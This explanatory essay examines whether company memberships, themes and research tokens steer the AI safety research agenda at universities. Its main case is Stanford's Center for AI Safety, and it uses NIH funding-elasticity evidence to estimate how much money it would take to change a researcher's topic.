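# Do company sponsors change which AI safety problems universities study?

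## Ways company money can change what a university center studies

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through faults, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Universities do some of this research with money from governments, foundations, companies and their own budgets. Some university centers sell annual memberships to companies, and at a few of them a member that pays more may pick or help define a research theme, which is a broad area of work such as the verification of neural networks. This could lead to steering, meaning a funder's influence on which questions researchers study. The company's money might change the center's topic mix, which is the share of effort that goes to each problem, or it might pay for work that would have been done anyway.

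Businesses funded only 5.4 percent of the $117.7 billion that US universities spent on research and development in fiscal 2024, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026). Nonprofit organizations funded 5.7 percent and the federal government 55 percent. In computer and information sciences, the business share was slightly lower, at 4.8 percent ($188 million of $3,956 million). But the survey has no separate category for AI safety, and a national average doesn't show what happens at one center with a dozen researchers, where a single member's fee might pay for a post. Companies may also influence more research than they fund. *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010) cites estimates that industry influences 20 to 25 percent of university research once one counts matching grants and jointly funded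 centers, but those estimates rely on figures from 1994.

### The problems that safety researchers work on

Robustness research aims at systems that keep working when their inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a reliable system can still do damage. Verification is stricter than robustness testing because it requires a mathematical proof that a system stays within stated bounds. Alignment research asks whether AI systems behave according to what humans intend, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) puts it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing and why, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests could expose misalignment before it does harm. Evaluation covers benchmarks, audits and tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers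 also study harms from deployed systems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that constrain AI developers.

These areas differ a lot in size. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counted 177 papers on benchmarks and test environments and 150 on risk assessments and audits, compared with 44 on error bounds and formal verification.

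Researchers also disagree about which topics count as AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included one form of robustness among its five problems, and according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that paper turned early philosophical worries into a technical agenda. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies the robustness of narrow or deployed models as "reliability" and discrimination as "AI ethics". Under that narrower definition, interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) account for 72 percent of safety papers, and a center that proves properties of small neural networks might not count as a safety center. Any claim that a sponsor changed the mix of safety research therefore depends on how one defines safety.

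### Gifts, memberships and contracts

Universities sort company money largely by what the company gets in return. A company that makes a gift gets, in principle, nothing. UIDP's *Contract Accord 11* (2019), a guideline from an association of universities and companies, rules out attaching a defined statement of work, rights to intellectual property or any recovery of unspent money to a gift. Companies get the most in return for sponsored research, in which one company signs a contract for a defined project with a work plan and a budget, and usually expects reports and some claim on the results. Harvard's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards* describes accountability for a gift as "more moral than legal" and for a sponsored award as more legal than moral.

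An affiliate program falls between the two. Companies pay an annual fee for access to researchers, students and events. UIDP's *Corporate Affiliate Programs Guide* (2020) distinguishes programs mainly for relationships, which have perhaps 10 to 100 members, from programs mainly for research, which usually have 10 to 30. A research program pools most of the fees, and an industry advisory board often comments on its priorities. Each member pays about as much as a small project would cost and gets access to everything the pooled fees fund.

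In practice, the labels can overlap. The University of Washington's Reality Lab, which works on virtual and augmented reality, is an affiliate program whose fees are gifts. UIDP warns companies that some professors may encourage them to call their support a gift because a gift gives the professor more freedom. Overhead gives both sides another reason to care about the label. The University of Illinois' *Industry and Private Funding* lists no overhead charge on gifts, normally 15 percent of direct costs on research under an affiliate program, and the full negotiated rate on sponsored research.

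Universities run these programs in the hope of gaining jobs for students, sponsored projects and a better chance at government grants, not for the fees. UIDP says the programs rarely bring in much direct income, and puts the cost of running a research-focused one at $250,000 to over $1 million a year before any research. Members of MIT's Industrial Liaison Program, which dates from 1948, account for roughly 40 percent of MIT's corporate gifts and single-sponsor research spending. Companies often join to recruit. Virginia Tech names access to faculty and graduate students as a primary motive for joining. A company that joins to hire people may have no wish to steer the research, although it may still favor centers that train students in the skills it needs.

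### From a suggestion to a veto

The weakest right a member can have is to suggest topics. The University of Illinois gives affiliate members no specific direction over the work, and Stanford's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019) leaves the choice of topic to faculty. Earmarking is a stronger right, which lets the company choose the area its money should go to while someone at the university still chooses the project. UIDP reports that companies like to earmark part of their fee, and names CyLab, the security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as a program that allows it. Even a gift can be earmarked for a field or a named researcher.

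A company that helps define a research theme has influence earlier, because the theme affects which proposals researchers write. In 2008, for example, the University of Texas at Austin and a group of energy companies set up the Advanced Energy Consortium. Washburn reports that its agreement put 95 percent of the budget into tiny sensors for oil and gas fields, an area the companies had chosen in advance. Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project, which began in 2002 with $225 million from ExxonMobil, General Electric, Toyota and Schlumberger, paid for research on low-emission technology. Critics on campus pointed out that none of the money could go to studying climate change itself.

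Some sponsors also vote on individual projects. A sponsor with one vote in thirty can do little more than make suggestions, while one with half the votes can block a project. BP and the academic side each held four seats on the board of the Energy Biosciences Institute, a $500 million venture led from Berkeley. Inside Higher Ed noted that this let the academics block BP, but Washburn doubted that they ever would, because BP controlled the money. A Cornell faculty committee had concluded in 2004 that a sponsor may have a voice in management but should not have equal representation.

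A sponsor has the most control when it can refuse any project. The four companies in the Stanford energy project held all four votes on its management committee, Stanford's director had none, and no award became final without the committee's approval. Washburn had outside lawyers review ten such agreements, worth $833 million in company funding over ten years. Eight of them let the sponsors control the evaluation and selection of faculty proposals. University representatives immediately disputed Washburn's report, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). Sally Benson, who directed the Stanford project, replied that independent peer review had selected every full-term research program after the first awards. The lawyers answered that the contract did not require peer review, so the companies could drop it.

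Both sides can be right, because a sponsor may go years without using a right its contract gives it. The lawyers did not compare the funded projects with those faculty would have chosen on their own, so Washburn's figures measure how much power sponsors held but cannot show how much the mix of topics changed.

A company can have influence even without a formal right. UIDP advises organizers to invite their best prospects to a workshop before launch, listen to them, and modify the program's scope and fees. Members can also leave. BP ended a biofuels contract with Arizona State University in 2009 because it no longer wanted to pursue that line of work, but the Department of Energy later gave the project a grant of about $5.2 million.

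### Steering is different from bias

Most research on company funding examines how it affects a study's results, rather than which questions researchers choose to study. In medicine, it is well known that studies tend to favor the products of the companies that pay for them. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

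Companies can steer research without distorting its results. *The Science for Profit Model* describes company research that may be methodologically sound but is safe for the company because of its topic. For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports an analysis of projects with food-industry sponsors, in which 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity as a health risk and 10 percent with highly processed food. All of those studies could be correct, and the effects of processed food on people would still get less study than they deserve.

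The usual defenses against bias, such as replication, open data and plans registered in advance, don't address the problem of questions that nobody studies. An AI safety center could publish valid proofs about small networks for years while hardly anyone there studied discrimination by systems already in use, and referees would have no grounds to object to any single paper.

The choice of question can also influence the answer. The same review of industry and health research describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Choosing these comparisons makes a result favorable to the company more likely.

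### Four routes from payment to topic mix

A funder can steer research through redirection, where a researcher changes topic because of the funder, or through selection, where the funder supports people who already work on what it wants, so that they grow in number and output. Philosophers of science have formally modelled how selection can shift a whole field without anyone in it changing their mind. The effect on other work is called addition if new money adds work on one topic and the amount of other work stays the same, and displacement if one topic grows at the expense of another.

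A hypothetical center has ten researchers, four working on verification and six on harms in deployed systems. Each researcher costs $200,000 a year. A company that wants more verification research pays the center $400,000 a year.

| What happens | Verification | Harms | Verification's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Redirection | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Selection | 8 | 6 | 57% |
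| Addition | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Displacement | 8 | 4 | 67% |

With redirection, two of the harms researchers take the company's money and change subject, and the center buys computers with the salary money it saves. With selection, the company funds the existing verification group, which hires two like-minded people and publishes more. Because of that record, the group wins a government grant that pays for another two. With addition, the center hires two verification specialists and changes nothing else. With displacement, the company requires the center to match its payment. The center raises its $400,000 by letting two harms researchers' contracts lapse, and hires four verification specialists with the combined money. The center loses a third of its harms work even though no researcher has changed topic.

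Real cases fit more than one of these terms. The redirection row also involves displacement, and the selection row also counts as addition because the six harms researchers are still there. If the center had spent the salaries it saved on two new harms researchers, redirection would have ended with six and six, as addition did.

### Why a before-and-after count is not enough

Suppose each researcher writes two papers a year. Verification papers then rise from 8 to 12 under both redirection and addition. Counting harms papers helps distinguish the two, since they fall from 12 to 8 under redirection and stay at 12 under addition. But they also stay at 12 under redirection if the center hires replacements, and a fall to 8 could also come from a government grant ending that year. The company might not have caused the rise in verification papers either, if students everywhere had taken up the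 subject.

Dealing with that last problem requires a comparison group of similar centers without the sponsor over the same years. If verification's share rises from 40 to 60 percent at the sponsored center and from 40 to 50 percent at the others, the sponsor's estimated effect is 10 percentage points, not 20. This estimate assumes that, without the sponsor, the share would have changed by the same amount at all the centers. Researchers can partly check that assumption by looking at earlier years.

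*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for government pressure. In early 2025, word spread that US agencies were screening research grants for flagged words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Using 28,081 economics working papers from 2020 to mid-2026, the study compares US universities that rely more on federal money with those that rely less, and with British ones. Before the screening became known, trends in the two US groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the probability that a paper used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the universities that relied more on federal money. About half of that fall came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects, which suggests that authors did more than reword their abstracts.

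The evidence on individuals was less firm. Rohner and colleagues compared authors with their own earlier work. The estimate held up when they classed each paper by the universities of its whole team, but it shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when they classed authors by their own university alone.

A study of company sponsors would need the same design, but with more records. It would have to follow individual researchers from before the sponsor arrived to separate redirection from selection. It would also need the posts and budgets for every topic at the center, including those the sponsor ignored, to separate addition from displacement. A harder problem is that companies choose which centers to sponsor, and may choose those already moving toward the company's interests. The best comparison would be with centers that sought the same sponsor and failed to get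 it, but there seems to be no list of them.

Much of the older evidence on whether company ties skew academic agendas comes from surveys, interviews and case studies. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that these studies disagree, and that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choice of topic.

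## Stanford's Center for AI Safety and its paid research themes

Companies that pay the Stanford Center for AI Safety $150,000 a year get "engagement" with one research theme, and companies that pay $300,000 get two. The center is part of Stanford's School of Engineering. Its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for companies that might join, lists three co-directors, 16 other affiliated professors, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students as of February 2026.

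The center divides its research into five areas. The first is autonomous and safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, aircraft and surgical robots. The second is verification, testing and certification. The third, foundation model safety, studies how large language models fail, and includes work on alignment and resistance to hostile inputs. The fourth is collaboration between people and AI, including interpretability and human oversight. The fifth is fairness, accountability, governance and policy. Under the narrower definition in *Whose Safety?*, only the third area and parts of the fourth would count as AI safety.

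### What each tier includes

The center has changed its tiers since 2024, when a brochure from the Stanford Center for AI Safety offered companies two levels of membership.

| Level | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | None | Supporter, $50,000: events, logo display |
| Middle | Associate, $100,000: retreats, seminar notices, student résumés | Associate, $150,000: one research theme, recruiting, a yearly meeting with faculty |
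| Top | Core, $300,000: help in defining the research agenda and a flagship project, a seat on the Board of Advisors, a visiting scholar | Strategic, $300,000: two research themes, help in defining flagship projects, support for named research or a named scholar, two faculty meetings a year |

The top price stayed the same, but the rights that go with it changed. In 2024, core members could help define the whole center's agenda and "participate in the leadership". The 2026 benefits include no board seat, and a visiting scholar now costs $75,000 extra, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Industry Affiliates Program*. Strategic members can still work with professors to define flagship projects.

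Companies at the middle membership level, Associate, gained influence. In 2024, the listed benefits for an Associate included access to researchers and students but no say over topics. An Associate now pays $50,000 more and gets a research theme. The new package also includes a spotlight at the annual summit and the right to nominate speakers, so the $50,000 is not the price of a theme alone. But a company no longer has to buy the most expensive membership to have some connection to the choice of research.

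The Board of Advisors may not have had much influence. The 2024 brochure does not describe its powers, and an advisory board's role can range from attending a yearly lunch to helping set a center's priorities.

### What Stanford's rules allow

The center promises companies "direct influence on research direction" and says that Strategic members help define flagship projects on their own most pressing safety problems. Stanford allows members of affiliate programs much less influence. They may suggest research activities, but faculty select the topics and participants and direct the work.

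These statements are compatible if "influence" means making suggestions that professors often accept but can turn down. The center's 2024 brochure both offered Core members a part in defining the agenda and affirmed that faculty are free to pursue topics of their choice. The center's published terms don't give companies a vote on projects or a veto, unlike some of the energy agreements that Washburn reviewed.

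The themes are harder to reconcile with the rules on money. Under the university's policy, membership fees are unrestricted income, and the faculty who manage the program decide how to spend them. A company may ask to support a particular area or a named professor's work only with money it gives on top of the fee, and even then the program's director decides how to use it. The center's brochure repeats the rule about extra money. Yet the themes come with the basic fee, and so does "Named Research/Scholar Support" for Strategic members.

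Neither the brochure nor the center's website defines "theme engagement". There are at least three things it could mean:

- The company meets the researchers who work on a theme and hears about their results. This fits the policy easily and might have little effect on topics.
- The company names a theme it cares about, and professors take that into account when they plan their work. This also fits, because the professors still decide.
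- The center spends the company's fee on the theme the company picked. This would be earmarking, and it conflicts with the rule that fees are unrestricted.

The center's website invites companies to collaborate on "defining and sponsoring research projects", which seems to go beyond the first meaning. Torc, a company that develops self-driving trucks, announced in June 2025 that membership would let it "sponsor, collaborate in, and coauthor research" with the center. But Stanford's policy says that an affiliate program involves no budget or specific work plan, and it refers companies that want a more directed relationship to sponsored research or gifts. Press releases are a poor guide to who decides what, and Torc may have used the word "sponsor" loosely.

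Stanford reviews each affiliate program every year and requires it to report its tiers and prices, members, total income for the previous year, and any other relationship between its professors and a member company, such as consulting or stock ownership. University officials have therefore probably seen the center's tiers and accepted some interpretation of them. A researcher who obtained these forms could replace the fee estimate below with real figures, but would still need spending records to learn which topics the money funded.

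### Who pays

The February 2026 brochure lists three company members. The consulting firm Accenture and Torc, an independent subsidiary of Daimler Truck, are "Core" members, a label left over from the 2024 tiers. The only Associate is NRI, probably the Japanese consultancy Nomura Research Institute. The center also lists two federal sponsors, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Its additional sponsors are Ford, Siemens, GE Global Research, IBM, and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The center doesn't say how much each gave or when.

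The list includes no frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the center's professors have other ties to large AI companies. Azalia Mirhoseini previously worked at Anthropic on the reliability of its Claude models, Marco Pavone is also a research scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Somil Bansal has collaborated with Google. Those ties might affect what the professors study, but that influence would not come through membership fees.

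The center's members mostly build AI into other products or advise companies that do, so this is not a case of the leading AI labs paying academics to study the labs' own models. Torc's interests are clear because it has said that it wants safer machine learning for trucks it plans to sell in 2027. Accenture and NRI do not appear to have published a similar statement about what they want from the center, so there is little evidence for judging whether they have influenced its research.

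Member companies might not want to steer the research at all. The center also promotes membership as a way to recruit students, prepare for AI regulation, and signal a commitment to responsible AI "to regulators, customers, and the public". A company that joins for its reputation gets that benefit regardless of what the professors study.

### How much research the fees could pay for

The center does not publish its fee income. At list prices, two Core members at $300,000 each and one Associate at $150,000 would pay $750,000 a year. This estimate would fall to $700,000 if NRI still pays the 2024 price of $100,000, while visiting scholars and extra contributions would raise it. Stanford deducts an infrastructure charge from the fees, currently 8 percent outside the medical school according to Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs*. That would leave about $690,000 of the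 $750,000.

Graduate students do most of a center's hands-on research, so the cost of a student is a useful unit. The minimum pay for a standard half-time research assistantship in 2026-27 is $58,460 a year, according to Stanford VPGE's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions*. The project also pays part of the student's tuition. Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026) reports that a lab saves about $8,500 per assistant when the university covers another 20 percent of tuition, which implies that full tuition for three quarters is about $42,500. The university covers this extra share only on grants that carry the full overhead rate, which affiliate fees do not. When affiliate fees fund the student, the university therefore pays 40 percent of tuition and the project pays 60 percent, or about $25,500.

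One student therefore costs about $84,000 a year, before benefits, travel and computing. If the center spent all the fees on students, it could pay for about eight, roughly a quarter of its 30 or more.

The true number of students is probably lower, since the fees also have to cover staff and events. If running costs were $250,000 a year, the low end of UIDP's range, the remaining $440,000 would be enough for five students. At the high end, the fees would not cover the running costs.

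These numbers put a rough limit on the direct effect. Suppose the center has exactly 30 students, the fees pay for eight of them, and all eight work on themes the members chose. The themes' share of student effort then rises by about 27 percentage points if none of the eight would otherwise have worked on them, and not at all if all eight would have. If the fees pay for five students instead, the upper limit falls to about 17 points. I suspect the real effect is well below either limit, because professors tend to admit students who already share their interests.

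Members could also have an effect beyond the students they pay for. By this estimate, Torc and Accenture each provide 40 percent of the fees. The center would like members to commit for three years, but they renew annually, so a director who wants a renewal has a reason to keep the member's favorite project going. Stanford also requires every affiliate program to have at least two active company members and may deactivate a program that has fewer, so the center's program would be at risk if two of its three companies left.

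### Founders' fields and members' interests

The center leans toward verification and autonomous machines, topics a truck company like Torc would want it to study, but it did so long before Torc joined in 2025. An early, undated brochure from the center lists four professors. Clark Barrett and David Dill worked on formal verification, Mykel Kochenderfer on decisions under uncertainty, and Dorsa Sadigh on autonomous systems that interact safely with people. The center then had three broad topics: formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency, which included fairness and explanation. By 2024 the team had grown to 15 professors, but the three topics and their subheadings were the same.

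The center already existed when Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019, since Research Live's *Stanford University launches AI institute* lists it as one of the institute's partners. Sadigh's interest in verification goes back further, to at least 2016, when *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry) described five challenges in building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematical requirements.

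Torc seems to have gone to Stanford for work that was already under way. In FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez, who directs safety assurance at Torc, named two techniques that interested the company. One is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. In the version Lopez described, a large language model compares road images with training images and flags things the training set covers badly, such as a tumbleweed or a billboard showing a stop sign. Lopez credited Pavone with leading research on this.

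The other technique, adaptive stress testing, simulates disturbances to a vehicle's sensors, such as fog, dust or a blocked camera, and checks whether the driving system can still plan a safe path. Kochenderfer helped develop it, and the Federal Aviation Administration has already drawn on it in its work on collision avoidance for commercial aircraft. Torc chose researchers who already worked on its problems, and it seems much less likely to have redirected their research.

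A rough count of professors also shows no sign of a shift toward Torc's interests. Going by the center's descriptions of their work, seven of 15 professors (47 percent) worked mainly on verification, robots or autonomous vehicles in 2024, compared with eight of 19 (42 percent) in February 2026. Over that period, five professors joined the list and one left. Of the five who joined, only Bansal works on verification and autonomous systems. The others work on robust optimization, AI ethics, interpretable machine learning, and the effects of AI on mental health.

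I don't put much weight on this count. It treats a professor who spends one afternoon a month on safety the same as a co-director, and all three co-directors work on verification or autonomous systems. Torc had been a member for less than eight months when the 2026 brochure came out, too short for most new projects to produce papers, let alone lead to new appointments. I also have no comparison center. The count does rule out a large and sudden change in who belongs to the center.

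The center's own labels for its research are an even less reliable measure. In September 2026 the home page of the Stanford Center for AI Safety also listed five areas: formal methods, learning and control, transparency, governance and policy, and human-AI interaction. The first three are the 2024 topics. Autonomous vehicles and foundation models were not on the list, although the brochure for companies gave each its own area and put autonomous systems first. The center may simply describe the same work differently to different readers. Comparing the 2024 topics with the 2026 brochure would suggest that the center had moved toward vehicles, but comparing them with the 2026 home page would not.

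The founders' fields could also reflect an earlier influence from industry. Stanford's AI lab had a research center with Toyota, and Kochenderfer said in a statement on the Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates* page that its purpose was to make human-driven vehicles safer, enable self-driving cars and produce robots. Ford, Siemens and GE have also supported the safety center at some point. Company money may have helped build up vehicle safety research at Stanford years before Torc arrived, alongside federal money for aviation. Checking this would require tracing the founders' grants and papers back to before they had any company sponsor.

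### Wallets and tokens elsewhere at Stanford

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives companies more explicit control over where their money goes. The safety center is one of HAI's affiliated centers, and the two share several professors. A company that joins HAI at a high enough level gets a "wallet", a part of its fee that it can direct toward research and other activities.

Membership in Stanford HAI's corporate affiliate program cost $1 million a year in 2022 and came with a $400,000 wallet (*HAI Corporate Affiliate Program*, 2022). Members could spend the wallet on up to four research tokens at $85,000 each, or on executive education, visiting scholars and student recruitment. HAI told companies they could use tokens to support projects across Stanford that fit "their priorities and corporate agendas". AI safety was one of nine focus areas, with Barrett as its contact,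 so a company could have supported safety research without joining the Center for AI Safety.

HAI has since added tiers. Stanford HAI's *Industry* page lists the 2026 prices below, and its *HAI Founding Members Program* gives the terms for founding members.

| HAI membership | Annual fee | Wallet | Wallet as share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate affiliate, 2022 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40% |
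| Strategic, 2026 | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | 55% |
| Impact, 2026 | $350,000 | $200,000 | 57% |
| Ecosystem, 2026 | $75,000 | None | 0% |
| Founding member | $5,000,000 | $1,155,000 | 23% |

Strategic members can direct more than half of their fee, up from 40 percent in 2022. They can engage with particular professors' projects, while Impact members support "thematic research areas". HAI tells Strategic members that they help shape the problems researchers work on, such as the safety of AI agents and robots.

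The Stanford AI Lab follows the university's policy more closely. According to the lab's *Affiliates* page, members pay $250,000 a year in unrestricted support, and an additional token costs $85,000 on top of that fee, whereas HAI's wallet comes out of its membership fee. A company may ask the lab to spend additional money on a particular area or professor, but the program's director decides.

HAI says that its program follows the same university policy. That may be true in practice, because a token is only an offer, which a professor can refuse. But $85,000 is almost exactly what a student costs for a year by the estimate above, so a professor who needs to support a student has a good reason to accept. A token also shows what the company wants more clearly than a theme does.

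In the 2024-25 academic year, HAI's industry programs funded more than 50 new projects that benefited over 40 professors, according to its annual report (Stanford HAI, 2025). The report describes the projects as applied AI research, with examples from user experience, financial technology, insurance and marketing. One of four highlighted papers is about statistical arbitrage, a trading strategy. These are subjects one would expect companies to choose, but the report does not list all the projects or include what the same professors would have worked on otherwise.

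Two of the four professors whose papers the report highlights also belong to the safety center. HAI says that research tokens "catalyzed" Diyi Yang's work on AI agents and language technology, which covers safety and fairness. Kochenderfer received support for a paper on how decentralized organizations can govern their use of AI. This topic differs from stress-testing aircraft and trucks, so the support might have redirected his research from verification toward governance. But he or a student might equally have wanted to study it anyway. Either way, company money at Stanford also supports work outside the technical problems of vehicle makers.

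The programs also share members. Accenture was the founding member of HAI's affiliate program in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *About* page, and the Stanford AI Lab listed it as a member in April 2026. Counting only Accenture's fee to the safety center would leave out much of what the company pays Stanford for AI research. Google was also a member of the AI lab in April 2026, though it is not on the safety center's list. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has praised HAI's founding members program for its project-based collaborations. If frontier developers steer safety research at Stanford through memberships, they are more likely to do so through the AI lab or HAI than through the safety center.

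### What Stanford professors said in 2019

Some Stanford professors raised concerns about affiliate programs in The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019), before the safety center began to sell themes. Annual fees at the time ranged from $15,000 for the statistics program to $500,000 for the top level of a computing laboratory. Some programs already gave their highest-paying members a formal role. The Natural Gas Initiative, for example, gave companies that paid $250,000 a permanent seat on a board that helped set research priorities.

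John Ioannidis, who studies how research is done and co-directs Stanford's Meta-Research Innovation Center, warned that conflicts of interest can "distort research agendas, even subconsciously". If he is right, asking professors whether sponsors influenced them will not settle whether it happened. But he cited evidence of bias in conclusions, not of influence over which problems researchers study. The finding was that company-sponsored studies are three times as likely to reach conclusions that favor industry.

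Ioannidis thought that universities and companies could work together fruitfully under clear and transparent rules. He wanted Stanford to judge each relationship separately rather than ban affiliate programs. Rob Reich, a political scientist who then directed Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, agreed about transparency. He wanted outsiders to be able to examine the conditions attached to any program, and said that teaching and research should not depend on funders' interests.

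The safety center does fairly well by Reich's standard on prices and members, because it publishes both. It also promises to share all results from member funding with the public. It could easily meet the rest of the standard by publishing which themes each member picked, which projects the fees paid for, and which suggestions the professors turned down. The rejected suggestions would be especially informative, because if professors never reject any, either the program suits its sponsors very well or it isn't very independent of them.

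The reporters also contacted the 18 professors at the Stanford AI Lab, whose affiliate program then cost $200,000 a year. Each was unaware of the program, didn't respond, or declined to comment. Professors who didn't know about the program could hardly have changed topics to please its members, but the reporters did not say how many of the 18 were unaware of it.

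## How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

Stanford's Center for AI Safety sells companies one research theme for $150,000 a year. Whether that could change what a professor studies depends on how much money it takes to get the professor to change topics, and the best estimate of that amount comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much extra funding scientists wanted to move away from their past work. Even a small move took a fourfold increase in the funding a scientist could expect.

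### Targeted calls at the NIH

Scientists who apply to the NIH can usually propose almost anything that fits its broad mission. The NIH also issues targeted calls, or "requests for applications", which set money aside for objectives it has chosen. In one call, it asked for new technologies to study the microbes in the human body. A scientist who sees such a call can adapt a project to fit it, or ignore it and enter the open competition with the work they had already planned. A professor faces a similar choice when a company offers money for research on a particular theme.

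NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the NIH has no active grants. If scientists avoid those areas because they find them dull or unpromising, Myers's price is too high, because it reflects their dislike of the topic as well as the difficulty of switching. Pressure from Congress could make the price too low, because members often request research on diseases with active lobbies, and those diseases also tend to offer good scientific opportunities. But the staff rarely write a call around a single request. When Congress asked for work on the Zika virus in 2016, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call that covered many dangerous viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

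### How Myers measured a change of topic

Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. He used the algorithm that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, uses to suggest related articles. It gives two documents, a and b, a similarity score by adding up their shared topics:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) is the share of all documents that mention topic j, and λ(j, x) is larger when document x mentions the topic more often. A shared topic adds more to the score when it is rare. For example, if λ is 2 for both documents, a topic they share adds 2 × 2 ÷ 0.25 = 16 if 25 percent of all documents mention it, and 2 × 2 ÷ 0.01 = 400 if only 1 percent do.

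Myers illustrates these similarity scores with an example in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. A scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Possible next projects, from most to least similar, are a dengue vaccine in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Neighboring projects on this list are about one standard deviation apart. Standard deviation is a common measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Most outsiders would say the first two projects are on the same topic.

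### How Myers estimated the price

Myers paired each scientist with each funding call, which gave about 20 million pairs, and estimated the probability that the scientist would apply. The average was about 1 in 1,800. He wanted to know how much this probability rose when the call was closer to the scientist's past work, and when it offered more money.

Competition complicates the second part. A call with more money attracts more applicants, which lowers everyone's chance of winning and puts some scientists off. A simple comparison would then make scientists look less interested in money than they are. Myers dealt with this in three steps:

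1. He predicted each scientist's probability of applying from the call's budget and its similarity to their work.
2. For each scientist, he added up everyone else's predicted probabilities to get the number of rivals that the scientist should expect.
3. He estimated the probability of applying again, this time holding the expected number of rivals constant.

In one version of the model, a budget one standard deviation larger raised the probability of applying by 2.4 in 10,000 before the correction and by 4.1 in 10,000 after it. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity still had a much larger effect, raising the probability by 17.5 in 10,000.

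Myers estimates that scientists value one standard deviation of similarity between a grant's topic and their own work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a sponsor can raise it by offering larger grants or making them easier to win. In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more expected funding changes similarity by about 1 percent.

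First-year NIH awards under the calls for targeted research were about 9 percent larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist, far short of four times as much. The calls could work at that price because most scientists who answered them already worked on similar topics. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, notes that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Even a public funder trying to redirect scientists therefore relies heavily on attracting those whose work is already close to the topic.

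### Comparing the price with a theme fee

The average NIH grant in Myers's data paid about $400,000 in its first year, including overhead. Quadrupling that to $1.6 million adds $1.2 million, which is eight times the Stanford center's $150,000 fee for one theme. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year, but the published abstract gives no dollar figure. By either estimate, the Stanford fee looks far too small to get an established professor to change topic even slightly.

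This comparison is rough, and some of the differences suggest that a company could pay less. Biomedical scientists often need new equipment when they change topic, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000. Someone who proves properties of neural networks mostly needs software, computing time and students. A theme may also be less than one standard deviation away from a professor's current work, as when a researcher who stress-tests aircraft software is asked about trucks. Myers estimated an average, but a company choosing among 19 professors needs only one who is willing.

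Other differences suggest that a company would have to pay more. The NIH grants date from around 2004, so the same research would cost more today. An NIH grant goes to the scientist who wins it, whereas a membership fee goes to a center that has to cover staff and events first. NIH grants also last several years and average $1.9 million in total, while a company can leave the center after one year.

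Still, $150,000 would have to be worth about eight times as much to a safety researcher as to a biomedical researcher to pay for a one-standard-deviation change in topic. That seems unlikely for a professor with several large grants, but more plausible for one who has just lost a grant and has a student to support.

### Do scientists move because of the money?

Myers's main estimate comes from decisions to apply, so it doesn't show whether the money changed what winners later studied. In his lecture slides, Myers says that targeted grants significantly changed the direction of winners' research and that the changes lasted. But Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, say of the same study that winners' papers were close to the call at first and became less similar to it after a few years. Both accounts could be true if winners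 returned only partway to their earlier topics.

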